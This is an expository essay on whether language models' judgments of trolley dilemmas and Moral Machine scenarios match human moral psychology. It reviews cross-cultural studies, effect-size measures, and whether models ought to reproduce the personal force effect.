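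*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of good and bad behavior while keeping the wording nearly the same. An earlier study had used the original descriptions, among others, to show that GPT-3.5 judges much as people do. In a sentence about someone cutting off a local elder's beard, for example, "to shame him" became "to shave him". The 374 American participants rated either the original or the altered sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both versions ten times each. On the beard sentence, the mean human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

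| | Correlation with people, original sentences | Correlation with people, altered sentences | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, did no better than Llama.

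The near-perfect agreement on the original sentences predicted poorly how the models would handle new ones. Some of the altered sentences are strange (one involves a man who stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens"), and a model might treat an odd word as a typo, although the instructions told everyone that such words were not errors. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may read more carefully. The sentences aren't sacrificial dilemmas, but trolley cases are far better known, so models are presumably more likely to recall them.

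*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tests this more directly by turning the trolley decision into an equivalent one about a crashing airplane. Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 63 on the trolley version and 84 on the airplane version. Most of the other models were also inconsistent. But they were small, and Zephyr gave no usable answer more than half the time, so the result is weak evidence about leading models.

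### Uniform answers and Cohen's d

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) made the first attempt to rerun Many Labs 2 on a language model. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, they gave 14 of its experiments to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. They could analyze only eight, because in the other six the model gave almost the same answer in every run. Three of the eight (37.5%) showed the same result as Many Labs 2.

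The uniform answers did not reflect stable opinions. In a questionnaire on moral values, the model described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, it described itself as liberal in 99.3%.

The problem persisted in later models. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) repeats Many Labs experiments with GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For some experiments, the answers were still too uniform to calculate an effect size.

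When a model's answers vary a little, a researcher can calculate d, but the standard deviation is often so small that it inflates d and makes it misleading. The sentence about the man and his wife shows how much this inflation matters. In the original version, he blocks her from leaving home or interacting with others. The table gives the ratings from Schröder and colleagues, with d calculated from them.

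| | Original, mean (SD) | Altered, mean (SD) | Change | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −3.00 (1.65) | −0.06 (2.47) | 2.94 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.98 (0.04) | −3.67 (0.22) | 0.31 | 2.0 |

People changed their ratings almost ten times as much as GPT-4o-mini did, measured in raw points on the same scale. This comparison correctly shows that people were more sensitive to the change in meaning. The model has the larger d, so comparing values of d would lead to the opposite conclusion.

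The problem is more obvious with yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o judged the switch sacrifice permissible in 99% of runs and the footbridge sacrifice in none, so the odds ratio is infinite and d is undefined. Only the gap in percentage points can be compared with the human figure.

Repeated runs of a model also aren't equivalent to a sample of people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that they violate the assumptions of standard statistical tests because they aren't independent of one another and vary too little. A thousand runs of GPT-4o give a precise estimate of how it responds to one prompt on one day, but a p-value that treats them as a thousand participants is far too small.

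These problems may help explain a general pattern. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarizes large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. Models also often produced larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original study had found none. Models are therefore least likely to match people on results like the interaction between personal force and intention, which was hard to establish even with people.

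### Changes between versions

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether models that give human-like answers also change them for human-like reasons. They gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and several from OpenAI and Meta, dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule such as "Do not kill" for a good reason. They then wrote variants that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family members.

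To limit the influence of wording, the study used three question formats with the options in both orders and asked each version ten times, which gives 60 answers per scenario. This is a much better measurement than a single prompt. Averaged over all models, each kind of variant made rule-breaking more likely, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the scenarios, each in one version. Their judgments shifted about as much as the models' did. Family ties moved them most (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most models reacted most to explicit benefits.

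The next table lists the best-matching model from each provider. "Agreement" is the share of unaltered scenarios on which the model and the human majority fell into the same category (break the rule, follow it, or undecided). The other columns are rank correlations across scenarios between the model's shifts and people's shifts.

| Model | Agreement | Benefits | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
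| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (Mistral 7B) | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people about as often as random guessing among the three categories would, but in two of the three columns its shifts were closer to theirs than any other model's were. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on the unaltered scenarios does not imply agreement on the changes. In the notation used for countries, a model can match a(c) without matching b(c), and vice versa.

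The conclusion is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. With 20 scenarios, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 18 do. The human data are also noisy. If the participants were spread evenly over the versions, about 33 people judged each one, and chance alone can move the difference between two such groups by up to 12 points, as much as the average shift. Even a model that matched people's true reactions exactly would show only a moderate correlation with these data.

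Few researchers have varied the factors behind the trolley cases separately. *MoCa* (2023) identifies personal force and the difference between means and side effect among the factors to consider when comparing models with people. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates dilemmas and independently switches personal force, intention and benefit to the agent on or off. Because the dilemmas are new, the models are less likely to answer from memory. They tested six models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

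Yang and colleagues report the effect of intention as a change in the log odds of acting. With text alone, the change for Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) was −0.42, or an odds ratio of 0.66. In Many Labs 2, the odds of accepting the loop sacrifice were 0.63 times the odds in the matching case where the death was a side effect. If Yang and colleagues' coefficient makes the same comparison, Llama's effect was about the size of the human one. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect of intention in text.

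When the same dilemmas were shown as pictures with the description embedded, the effect changed sign, to +0.06 for Llama and +0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. The models were now slightly more willing to act when the victim was a means. People don't seem to react this way, since visitors to Awad and colleagues' website also saw pictures and still found the loop sacrifice harder to accept than the switch one. Baseline rates of acting changed even more. LLaVA, an older open model, acted in about 10% of text dilemmas and nearly all picture dilemmas, however many lives were at stake.

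Yang and colleagues had no human participants, and in their main text they report coefficients for intention and self-benefit but not for personal force. The personal force effect, the best-supported finding in the 45-country study, therefore remains poorly tested in models. The footbridge results can't isolate this effect, because the switch and footbridge cases also differ in intention.

### The Moral Machine on language models

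Scenarios from the Moral Machine lend themselves to large comparisons, since a program can generate them. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They mostly shared the strongest human preferences, such as sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but held them more rigidly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models and found that the proprietary ones and open ones above 10 billion parameters were relatively close to people. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

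The latest and largest run is *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Takemoto tested 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters on up to 10,000 generated scenarios each. For every model he calculated the nine AMCEs, then measured how far they were from the worldwide human values:

D = √( Σ (model's AMCE − human AMCE)² ), summed over the nine attributes

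Larger models are closer to people. D is proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so it falls by about 21% with each tenfold increase in parameters. The published regression implies a D of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 0.7 for one with 1 trillion. Models with extended reasoning were closer to people than other models of the same size, by roughly 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, but this advantage disappears near 1 trillion.

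A distance of 0.7, spread evenly over the nine attributes, would be an error of 0.23 in each AMCE, or 12 percentage points in the share of decisions. The range of AMCEs across countries in the original experiment suggests that a typical country is about 0.15 from the average one. On this rough estimate, even the largest models are four or five times as far from the average human answers as a typical country is. Some of that distance may come from the format, since people saw pictures and the models read text.

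D also doesn't distinguish an exaggerated preference from a wrong one. People's AMCEs for sparing humans, larger groups and the young are all around 0.5. A model that always spared all three, with an AMCE of 1 for each, and otherwise matched people exactly would have a D of about 0.87. All its preferences would be in the same direction as people's, but its D would be larger than the regression predicts for the largest models. Judging whether a model has human-like preferences requires the nine AMCEs themselves, which Takemoto has published.

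Takemoto argues that memory can't explain the results because the generated scenarios are too numerous to have appeared in the training text. This rules out recall of particular answers, but the models could still have learned the general pattern from articles about the Moral Machine, which report that people spare younger people and larger groups. The answers may also depend on how the scenarios are formatted. Sauter and Schirmer cite *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which re-examines the Moral Machine test on models, as evidence that trivial changes of format alter the answers.

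### Prompt language and country differences

If a model absorbs moral views from text, its answers might reflect Japanese views when it is asked in Japanese and French views when it is asked in French. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this idea in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 scenarios based on the Moral Machine, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each with the two groups in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. They tested 19 models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

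They dealt with refusals by writing the start of the answer, so the model only had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save. They also left out the words "swerve" and "keep going", because the models reacted to the word "swerving". For each language and model, they recorded the share of decisions that spared humans, larger groups, women, the young, the fit and people of high status. The human reference was the Moral Machine data from 130 countries, which they matched to languages using the distribution of each language's speakers across countries.

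Most of the models did not align well with human preferences. Alignment varied considerably between languages, but it was about as good for languages with few speakers as for major ones.

This variation doesn't show that the models follow national differences. Even if a model gave identical answers in every language, its distance from people would vary because people's preferences vary from country to country. A model that tracks culture has to change its answers in the same direction as people's when the language changes. It is much easier to establish whether the language of the prompt changes the answers than whether the changes reflect the views of the people who speak it, and *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) treats these as separate questions.

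A model that gives uniform answers can't easily match differences between countries. According to the country data in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Japan has the weakest preference for sparing more characters, with an AMCE of 0.374, which means sparing the larger group in about 69% of decisions. That is about 11 points below the countries with the strongest preference. A model that spares the larger group nearly every time in every language, including Japanese, can't reproduce this difference. The audit therefore tests only whether a model recognizes which countries have the weaker preference, which depends on the order of the countries and not on absolute rates.

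The human data in the multilingual comparison are also weaker than their size suggests, because the Moral Machine website offered its trolley cases in only ten languages. For most of the 107 languages, the reference comes from people who answered in another language.

The wording of a scenario also affects how much a model's moral ratings vary between languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares moral acceptability ratings across nine prompt languages. The ratings diverged most when a scenario implied the role of institutions without stating it. When the scenario stated this role explicitly, the divergence fell to the level of scenarios with no institutional content. Even among the ambiguous scenarios, the standard deviation across languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34. Two researchers who translate equally carefully could therefore disagree about whether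 a model's moral judgments depend on language because one of them wrote more explicit scenarios.

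## Which human results can serve as a reference

A researcher who claims that a language model judges like people has to choose a human result for comparison, and the human studies report very different ones. The table lists the main candidates. The acceptance rates for the 2009 footbridge stories come from *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), Joshua Greene's reply to a philosophical critic, which reports the yes-or-no answers from his team's experiment.

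| Study | Sample | Cases | Question | Order | Size of effect | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Web volunteers, 2003–04 | Switch, footbridge | Permissible? | Footbridge below switch | 78 points | Switch 89%, footbridge 11% |
| Greene and colleagues | 468 people in New York and Boston | Footbridge stories with pole, trapdoor and others | Acceptable? | Pole below trapdoor | 26 points; d = 0.40 on ratings | Trapdoor 59%, pole 33% |
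| Ahlenius and Tännsjö | Random samples, United States, Russia, China | Switch, loop, footbridge | "Should" (US, Russia), "permissible" (China) | Footbridge below switch | US 42 points, China 30 | US 81% and 39%, China 52% and 22% |
| Klein and colleagues | 15,305 people, mostly students, 36 countries and territories | Switch, footbridge, two loop-track cases | Permissible? | Footbridge below switch | 54 points | Switch 71%, footbridge 17% |
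| Awad and colleagues | 70,000 website visitors, 42 countries | Switch, loop, footbridge | What should the man do? | Switch, loop, footbridge | 30 points, switch to footbridge | 81%, 72%, 51% |
| Bago and colleagues | 27,502 mostly young people, 45 countries | Six, including pole and trapdoor | Acceptable, 1 to 9 | Pole below trapdoor | d = 0.29 to 0.51 by cluster | Ratings only |
| Winking and Koster, 2018 | 95 people in a Nicaraguan village | Switch, footbridge | Would you act? | Footbridge below switch, not significant | 15 points | Switch 94%, footbridge 78% |
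| Moral Machine experiment | 2.3 million website visitors, 130 countries compared | Self-driving car, two groups | What should the car do? | Spares humans, larger groups and the young in every country | AMCEs of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for these three | None |

In every study with both cases, people accepted the footbridge sacrifice less often than the switch sacrifice. The evidence is weakest for the Nicaraguan village, where chance could explain the gap. Personal force also lowered acceptance in both studies that compared the pole with the trapdoor. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, reports that the 45-country study by Bago and colleagues found the switch more acceptable than the footbridge in each country, but that study tested clusters of countries. The survey by Awad and colleagues is the better source for single countries.

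The studies now mostly agree on intention too. The 2009 loop experiment found no effect of intention without personal force. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, a later commentary on that work, Greene (2016) accepted that there is a relatively weak effect, as Many Labs 2 and the 45-country study found.

The interaction between personal force and intention is still unsettled outside the Western cluster. If a language model shows no interaction, that is evidence of a mismatch with Western participants, but it is weak evidence about how well the model matches Eastern participants, because the size of their interaction is unknown.

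The studies differ most on baseline rates. Acceptance ranges from 52% to 94% for the switch case and from 11% to 78% for the footbridge case. The strength of Moral Machine preferences also varies by country, with humans spared over pets in roughly 65% to 85% of decisions. Researchers disagree about whether some pairs of countries differ at all. Awad and colleagues cite *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* for the finding that Russians accepted all three sacrifices less often than a mixed American, Canadian and British sample, but add that the larger random survey did not replicate this. Yet in that survey, 81% of Americans and 63% of Russians accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, which is a large difference.

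Awad and colleagues argue that an order found in every country probably comes from basic cognitive processes and not from cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this claim. A reference for language models doesn't depend on the claim, because the order can describe people well whatever its cause.

### Acceptance rates within the United States

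Several teams have tested Americans, so the United States is a good place to check how stable a baseline rate is. One of the figures comes from *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014), which asked American learners of Spanish whether they would push the man.

| Study | American sample | Question | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | People in public places | Is it acceptable? | | 31% |
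| Ahlenius and Tännsjö | Random sample | Should the agent act? | 81% | 39% |
| Costa and colleagues | Learners of Spanish, reading in English | Would you act? | | 28% |
| Chandler and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Would you act? | 78% | 31% |
| Chandler and colleagues | Online panel, passed screening | Would you act? | 89% | 31% |

The rates for each case span 11 points. (Chandler and colleagues' participants imagined driving the trolley, which could matter for the switch column.)

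American visitors to the survey website probably accepted the footbridge sacrifice about half the time or more, at least 10 points above the other American samples. The United States was among the most accepting Western countries in the survey, and even Germany, which ranked 16th of the 24 European countries by average acceptance, had a footbridge rate of 49%. For comparison, the gap between Germany and China on the same website was 17 points.

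Differences between samples from one country can therefore be about as large as differences between countries, so a careless comparison could produce a misleading cultural finding. For example, the two surveys that included both Chinese and American participants found that the two groups differ on the footbridge sacrifice. Comparing separate samples would instead suggest that they agree, because 32% of Chinese website visitors and 31% of American crowdworkers accepted it.

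### Wording, foreign languages and generations

Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, collected 46 dilemmas from the literature and rewrote them to make them more comparable. They adjusted the number of words, the style and the format of the question, because earlier research had found that all three influence moral judgments.

The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment by Kusev and colleagues on the wording of the trolley problem. Earlier versions explained how to save the five workmen and asked people to say yes or no to doing so. Kusev and colleagues also explained that the only way to save the lone workman was to leave the switch alone, then asked people to choose between sacrificing one to save five and sacrificing five to save one. People were more willing to sacrifice the one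 in this fuller version.

Awad and colleagues' website also showed both outcomes, which may partly explain why its footbridge rate was so much higher than that of Many Labs 2, but nobody has tested this with these materials.

Costa and colleagues studied whether people judge a dilemma differently when they read it in a foreign language. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 317 people in four countries to read the footbridge case in their native language or in one they had learned later.

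| Native language, foreign language | Would push, native | Would push, foreign |
|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish (United States) | 28% | 44% |
| English, French (France) | 20% | 33% |
| Korean, English (South Korea) | 0% | 7.5% |
| English or Spanish, Hebrew (Israel) | 10% | 75% |
| All | 20% | 33% |

The Israeli group had only 18 people, and without it the rates are 21% and 31%. In a second experiment, 725 native speakers of Spanish or English judged both the footbridge and the switch case. The footbridge rate rose from 18% in the native language to 44% in a foreign language, while the switch rate stayed about the same (81% and 80%). The stable switch rate rules out random answering by confused readers, which would have pulled it down towards 50%. The rise in the footbridge rate was larger among people who rated their foreign-language skill as below average (32 points) than among the rest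 (20 points).

The 26-point rise is as large as the difference Greene and colleagues found between the pole and the trapdoor, but it is probably an overestimate. In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom read the stories in the same language, so a difference between classrooms could look like an effect of language. The first experiment randomized individuals and found a rise half as large. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later meta-analysis found only a very small effect, and only in footbridge-type dilemmas.

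Researchers also disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, again found the effect in the footbridge case but not in the switch case. But a foreign language weakened emotions in both cases, and this didn't account for the change in judgments. They suggest that people reading in a foreign language have less access to the norms they learned in their native language.

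Baseline rates may also change over time. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (*Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, 2018) found that younger people accepted sacrifices more readily than older ones. This could mean that people become less accepting as they age, or that recent generations started out more accepting. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked a panel the same dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. They also compared samples of the same age from different years, and the more recent sample was more accepting. Both results point to a difference between generations. If so, a country's baseline rate rises as younger people replace older ones, so a reference rate should include the year it was measured.

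The size of the generational change is unclear. Awad and colleagues cite 45% to 60% acceptance among people born after 1990, which fits poorly with Many Labs 2 and no better with Costa and colleagues' second experiment. Participants in that experiment, published in 2014, had a mean age of 21, so many of them were born in the early 1990s, yet only 18% would push the man when they read the story in their native language. Either the dilemmas or the samples must differ in ways that matter more than birth year. Bago and colleagues included the ordinary switch and footbridge cases partly to see whether the gap had shrunk over the years.

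### Translation and scale use

The foreign-language effect may help explain why countries differ in the 42-country survey, since many visitors probably read the stories in a foreign language. Vietnam's footbridge rate was 66%. Subtracting 13 points, the effect in Costa and colleagues' first experiment, leaves 53%, and subtracting 26 points leaves 40%, which is still above China's 32%. The effect appears only in the footbridge case, so if it contributed, countries that lacked a translation should have unusually high footbridge rates but ordinary switch rates. Researchers could check this in the public data by splitting the countries by language.

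The foreign-language effect can't explain the difference between Germany and China, because visitors could read the stories in German and in Chinese. The gap between those countries was also largest on the switch case, where a foreign language made no difference. The effect doesn't explain the Korean result either, because both the Korean and American groups read in their native language. None of the roughly 40 students who read the footbridge case in Korean would push the man, compared with 28% of the Americans who read it in English.

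Translation is harder to rule out, since "should", "permissible" and "acceptable" may not have exact equivalents. Bago and colleagues checked their translations more thoroughly than the other teams. After back-translation, their translators discussed the discrepancies, two fluent speakers who were not academics read the result, and each laboratory suggested changes for its own participants. Even so, Eastern participants found the material confusing about twice as often as Western ones.

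How people use a rating scale is easier to check. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, 31% of Chinese and 4% of British participants chose the midpoint, 5. If these participants would choose 5 whatever the story, an effect measured in points would shrink to 69% of its true size in the Chinese group and 96% in the British group. The Chinese effect would then look about 28% smaller than the British one, even if the remaining participants in both groups reacted identically.

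A 28% reduction isn't enough to explain the missing interaction in the Eastern cluster. It would shrink the Western interaction to about −0.9 points, which is still outside the Eastern interval. This explanation also doesn't fit the effect of personal force, which was larger in the Eastern cluster (0.85 points) than in the Western one (0.59).

If Eastern participants had crowded around the midpoint, their ratings should have varied less than Western ones, but they did not. Dividing each cluster's raw personal force effect by its d gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points in the Eastern cluster, 2.2 in the Southern and 2.0 in the Western. However, the Eastern cluster mixes participants from different countries, so its average could hide a tendency among Chinese participants to choose ratings near the midpoint.

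Scale use also can't explain differences in yes-or-no answers or in choices between two pictures, which have no midpoint. The difference between China and Western countries on the switch case appears in both formats, and in Gold and colleagues' experiment with real meals. Wording, language and sampling probably account for part of the variation between countries, but at least this difference looks cultural.

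### One odds ratio, several gaps

Even when two studies use the same wording, "the same effect" depends on the measure. Many Labs 2 reported an odds ratio of 11.54 between the switch and footbridge cases. Suppose that this ratio holds in several populations that differ only in how willing they are to push the man. The odds of accepting the switch sacrifice are then

switch odds = 11.54 × footbridge odds

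and the acceptance rate is the odds divided by one plus the odds. If 10% accept the footbridge sacrifice, the footbridge odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The switch odds are 1.28, which gives a switch rate of 1.28/2.28, or 56.2%.

| Footbridge rate | Switch rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.2% | 46.2 points |
| 17% | 70.3% | 53.3 points |
| 40% | 88.5% | 48.5 points |
| 60% | 94.5% | 34.5 points |

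The second row differs slightly from the Many Labs 2 result of 17% and 71% because of rounding. The gap between the two rates is widest, at about 55 points, when they are equally far from 50%, at 23% and 77%. It shrinks when the footbridge rate is high, because the switch rate can't go above 100%.

The real data contain a similar case. The average rates in the 42-country survey, 81% and 51%, give an odds ratio of 4.1. The Nicaraguan rates from 2018 give 4.0. By that measure the effects are practically identical, but the gap is 30 points in the first and 15 in the second. (The village sample is small, so its true odds ratio could be quite different.)

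The gap is the share of people whose answer depends on which version they read, so it is the measure to use for predicting survey results. The odds ratio is better if people say yes when their approval passes some threshold, because moving the threshold changes the gap even if the underlying difference in approval stays the same.

### Scoring three invented models

Suppose a researcher tests three models on the switch and footbridge cases. The errors in the table are in percentage points. The "rate error" is the average distance between a model's two acceptance rates and the human ones, and the "gap error" is the distance between the model's gap and the human gap. The human rates are 71% and 17% in Many Labs 2 and 81% and 51% in the 42-country survey.

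| Model | Switch | Footbridge | Odds ratio | Rate error, Many Labs 2 | Gap error, Many Labs 2 | Rate error, 42 countries | Gap error, 42 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 36% | 16.0 | 19 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| B | 62% | 26% | 4.6 | 9 | 18 | 22 | 6 |
| C | 94% | 58% | 11.3 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 6 |

Compared with the human results in Many Labs 2, model A has exactly the same gap, but both of its rates are 19 points too high. Model B's rates are much closer, but its gap is off by 18 points because one rate is too high and the other too low. Model C has almost exactly the human odds ratio of 11.54, but its rates are by far the furthest from the human ones.

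With the 42-country survey as the reference, model A now matches the human rates better than model B does, but it matches the human gap much less well. Model C, which was furthest from the human rates before, is now closest to them. All three models accept the footbridge sacrifice less often than the switch sacrifice, so they all pass a test of order under either reference. A researcher who reports that one of them is the "most human-like" has chosen a measure and a sample, and changing either can reverse the result.

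### What each kind of agreement requires

The order in which people rank the dilemmas is the soundest reference, since it depends least on who answered and how the question was worded, but it is an easy test. A model that answered at random would rank the footbridge below the switch half of the time and order all three trolley cases correctly one time in six. Models have probably also read about the result. A correct order in a little-known pair, such as the pole and the trapdoor, or in a new story with the same structure, is better evidence. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model that reverses the switch and footbridge cases differs from every population that researchers have sampled in large numbers.

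To compare the size of an effect in a model and in people, both need the same story, question and answer format, and the effect size has to be calculated with the same formula. In the 2009 experiment, for example, the effect size depends on the answer format and formula. Participants gave both ratings and yes-or-no answers. The ratings gave a d of 0.40 for personal force, while the yes-or-no rates of 59% and 33% give an odds ratio of 2.9, which converts to a d of about 0.59.

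The 0.40 is adjusted for how likely participants thought the plan was to work, which may explain part of the difference. But according to Greene's notes, a similar adjustment reduced the difference in ratings between the switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%. The 0.59 is also uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction because the pole group had only 72 people. Still, a researcher who asks a model for a yes or no and compares the result with 0.40 could misjudge it by half.

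Human effect sizes vary between samples, so a range is a better reference than a single figure. In the 45-country study, the personal force effect was 0.6 to 1.1 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the cluster. A model with an effect of 0.7 points is within that range, and one with an effect of 4 points is far outside it. For ratings, raw points are safer than Cohen's d, which a model's uniform answers can inflate.

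A baseline rate requires the most information, because the claim has to name a population. The American rates from the 2012 random samples are the best candidates, and they allow a comparison with American adults of that time on what the agent should do. The Chinese rates from the same survey are usable only for a question about permissibility. The figures from the 42-country survey describe visitors to a website, so a researcher can use them as a reference for those visitors but not for people in general.

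A model can match a human rate without weighing harm against lives saved as people do. Bago and colleagues note that a low rating on a single scale from unacceptable to acceptable could reflect either a strong objection to causing harm or little concern for the number of lives saved. They recommend methods that estimate the two separately, such as process dissociation. These methods would also show whether personal force strengthens the objection to harm or weakens the concern for the outcome, which the trolley ratings don't show.

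The spread of opinion needs to be measured separately from the mean. On a nine-point scale, people's ratings of a single story have a standard deviation of about 2 points in all three clusters, and a model whose ratings vary by 0.2 points doesn't reproduce that, even if its mean is right. Another kind of spread, which yes-or-no rates don't show, is in how individuals combine their answers. The website's average acceptance rates were 81% for the switch, 72% for the loop and 51% for the footbridge. If everyone who accepted the footbridge sacrifice also accepted the other two, and everyone who accepted the loop also accepted the switch, 51% of people would accept all three and 19% would accept none. If the three answers were unrelated, 30% would accept all three and 3% would accept none.

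A model that draws each answer independently would match all three rates and show the second pattern. People are probably much closer to the first, because someone willing to push a man to his death is unlikely to object to flipping a switch. Each visitor to the website answered all three cases, and the data are public, so a researcher can calculate the real shares. A researcher who wants to compare a model with those shares has to give it all three cases in the same conversation.

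The three strong preferences in the Moral Machine are a good reference for the direction of a model's preferences, but for their strength only if the model chooses between the same kinds of groups. The preference for sparing women is a poor reference for either, because it depends so much on the forced choice.

### Should a model show the personal force effect?

The personal force effect is the best-supported single-factor effect in this literature, so it is an obvious test for models. But matching people is desirable only if they are right or if the purpose is to predict what they will say, and Greene thinks they are wrong in this case.

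In his 2010 notes he sets out the argument in three steps. Experiments show that personal force strongly influences people's judgments of trolley cases. Whether the agent uses personal force is irrelevant to whether the act is acceptable. Therefore, people's judgments of these cases respond to something irrelevant and are at least somewhat unreliable.

The second step is a moral premise that no experiment can establish. Greene defends this kind of argument by analogy with research suggesting that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. If race ought to be irrelevant, some of those decisions are unfair. That conclusion depends on the research, even though the research doesn't prove the moral premise. Greene thinks nearly everyone also shares the premise that personal force ought to be irrelevant. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, he imagines a friend phoning from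 the tracks to ask for moral advice. One would hardly reply that it depends on whether the friend would have to push the man or could use a switch.

If Greene is right, a benchmark that rewards a model for showing the effect rewards it for copying a human error. This would be like giving an automated juror a higher score for reproducing the racial disparities of human juries.

Greene's notes answer a critique by the philosopher Selim Berker, who worries that whatever separates the footbridge case from the switch case may be morally relevant. Greene replies that the pole and trapdoor stories are nearly identical, so any other difference between them is unlikely to matter morally. This is convincing for that pair but doesn't extend to the footbridge and switch cases, which also differ in whether the death is a means of saving the others. A model that judged those two cases alike would be ignoring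 a distinction that many philosophers defend.

Greene is suspicious of that distinction as well. He suggests that people may be sensitive to it because of limits in how the mind represents actions, not because it reflects a moral truth. A chapter in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), which defends the principle of double effect, argues that this doesn't undermine the principle's rationale, because our intuitions may track a morally significant feature, intentional harm, even if imperfectly. Personal force could fit into this account as a rough cue, since someone who shoves another person usually means to harm him. The effect would then reflect a sound concern that goes wrong when a trapdoor does the same harm.

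Another reply accepts Greene's own standards. *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* defends the view that people who want to satisfy utilitarian standards must treat some of these intuitions as correct in their personal conduct, and not merely as useful. A person who calculates each time whether to use force might do more harm than one who simply believes it is wrong. Greene's 2016 commentary can be used to support this reply. He favors a theory in which gut reactions come from what a type of action has usually led to, and he writes that such reactions can be "both generally sensible and, in some cases, deeply misguided." The reply concerns conduct, so it matters more for a model that acts on someone's behalf than for one that only comments on a story.

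If personal force is irrelevant, the pole and trapdoor cases deserve the same verdict. A model could give the same verdict by accepting both sacrifices or by rejecting both.

In Greene's dual-process theory, emotional reactions drive the typical refusal to push, while deliberate reasoning drives the judgment that five lives outweigh one. He argues that people who simply count lives don't respond to personal force, so the discovery of its effect casts doubt only on the refusals. Berker thinks judgments in favor of the sacrifice may be just as suspect. Someone who agrees with him could take the same data to show that people are too willing to use the trapdoor.
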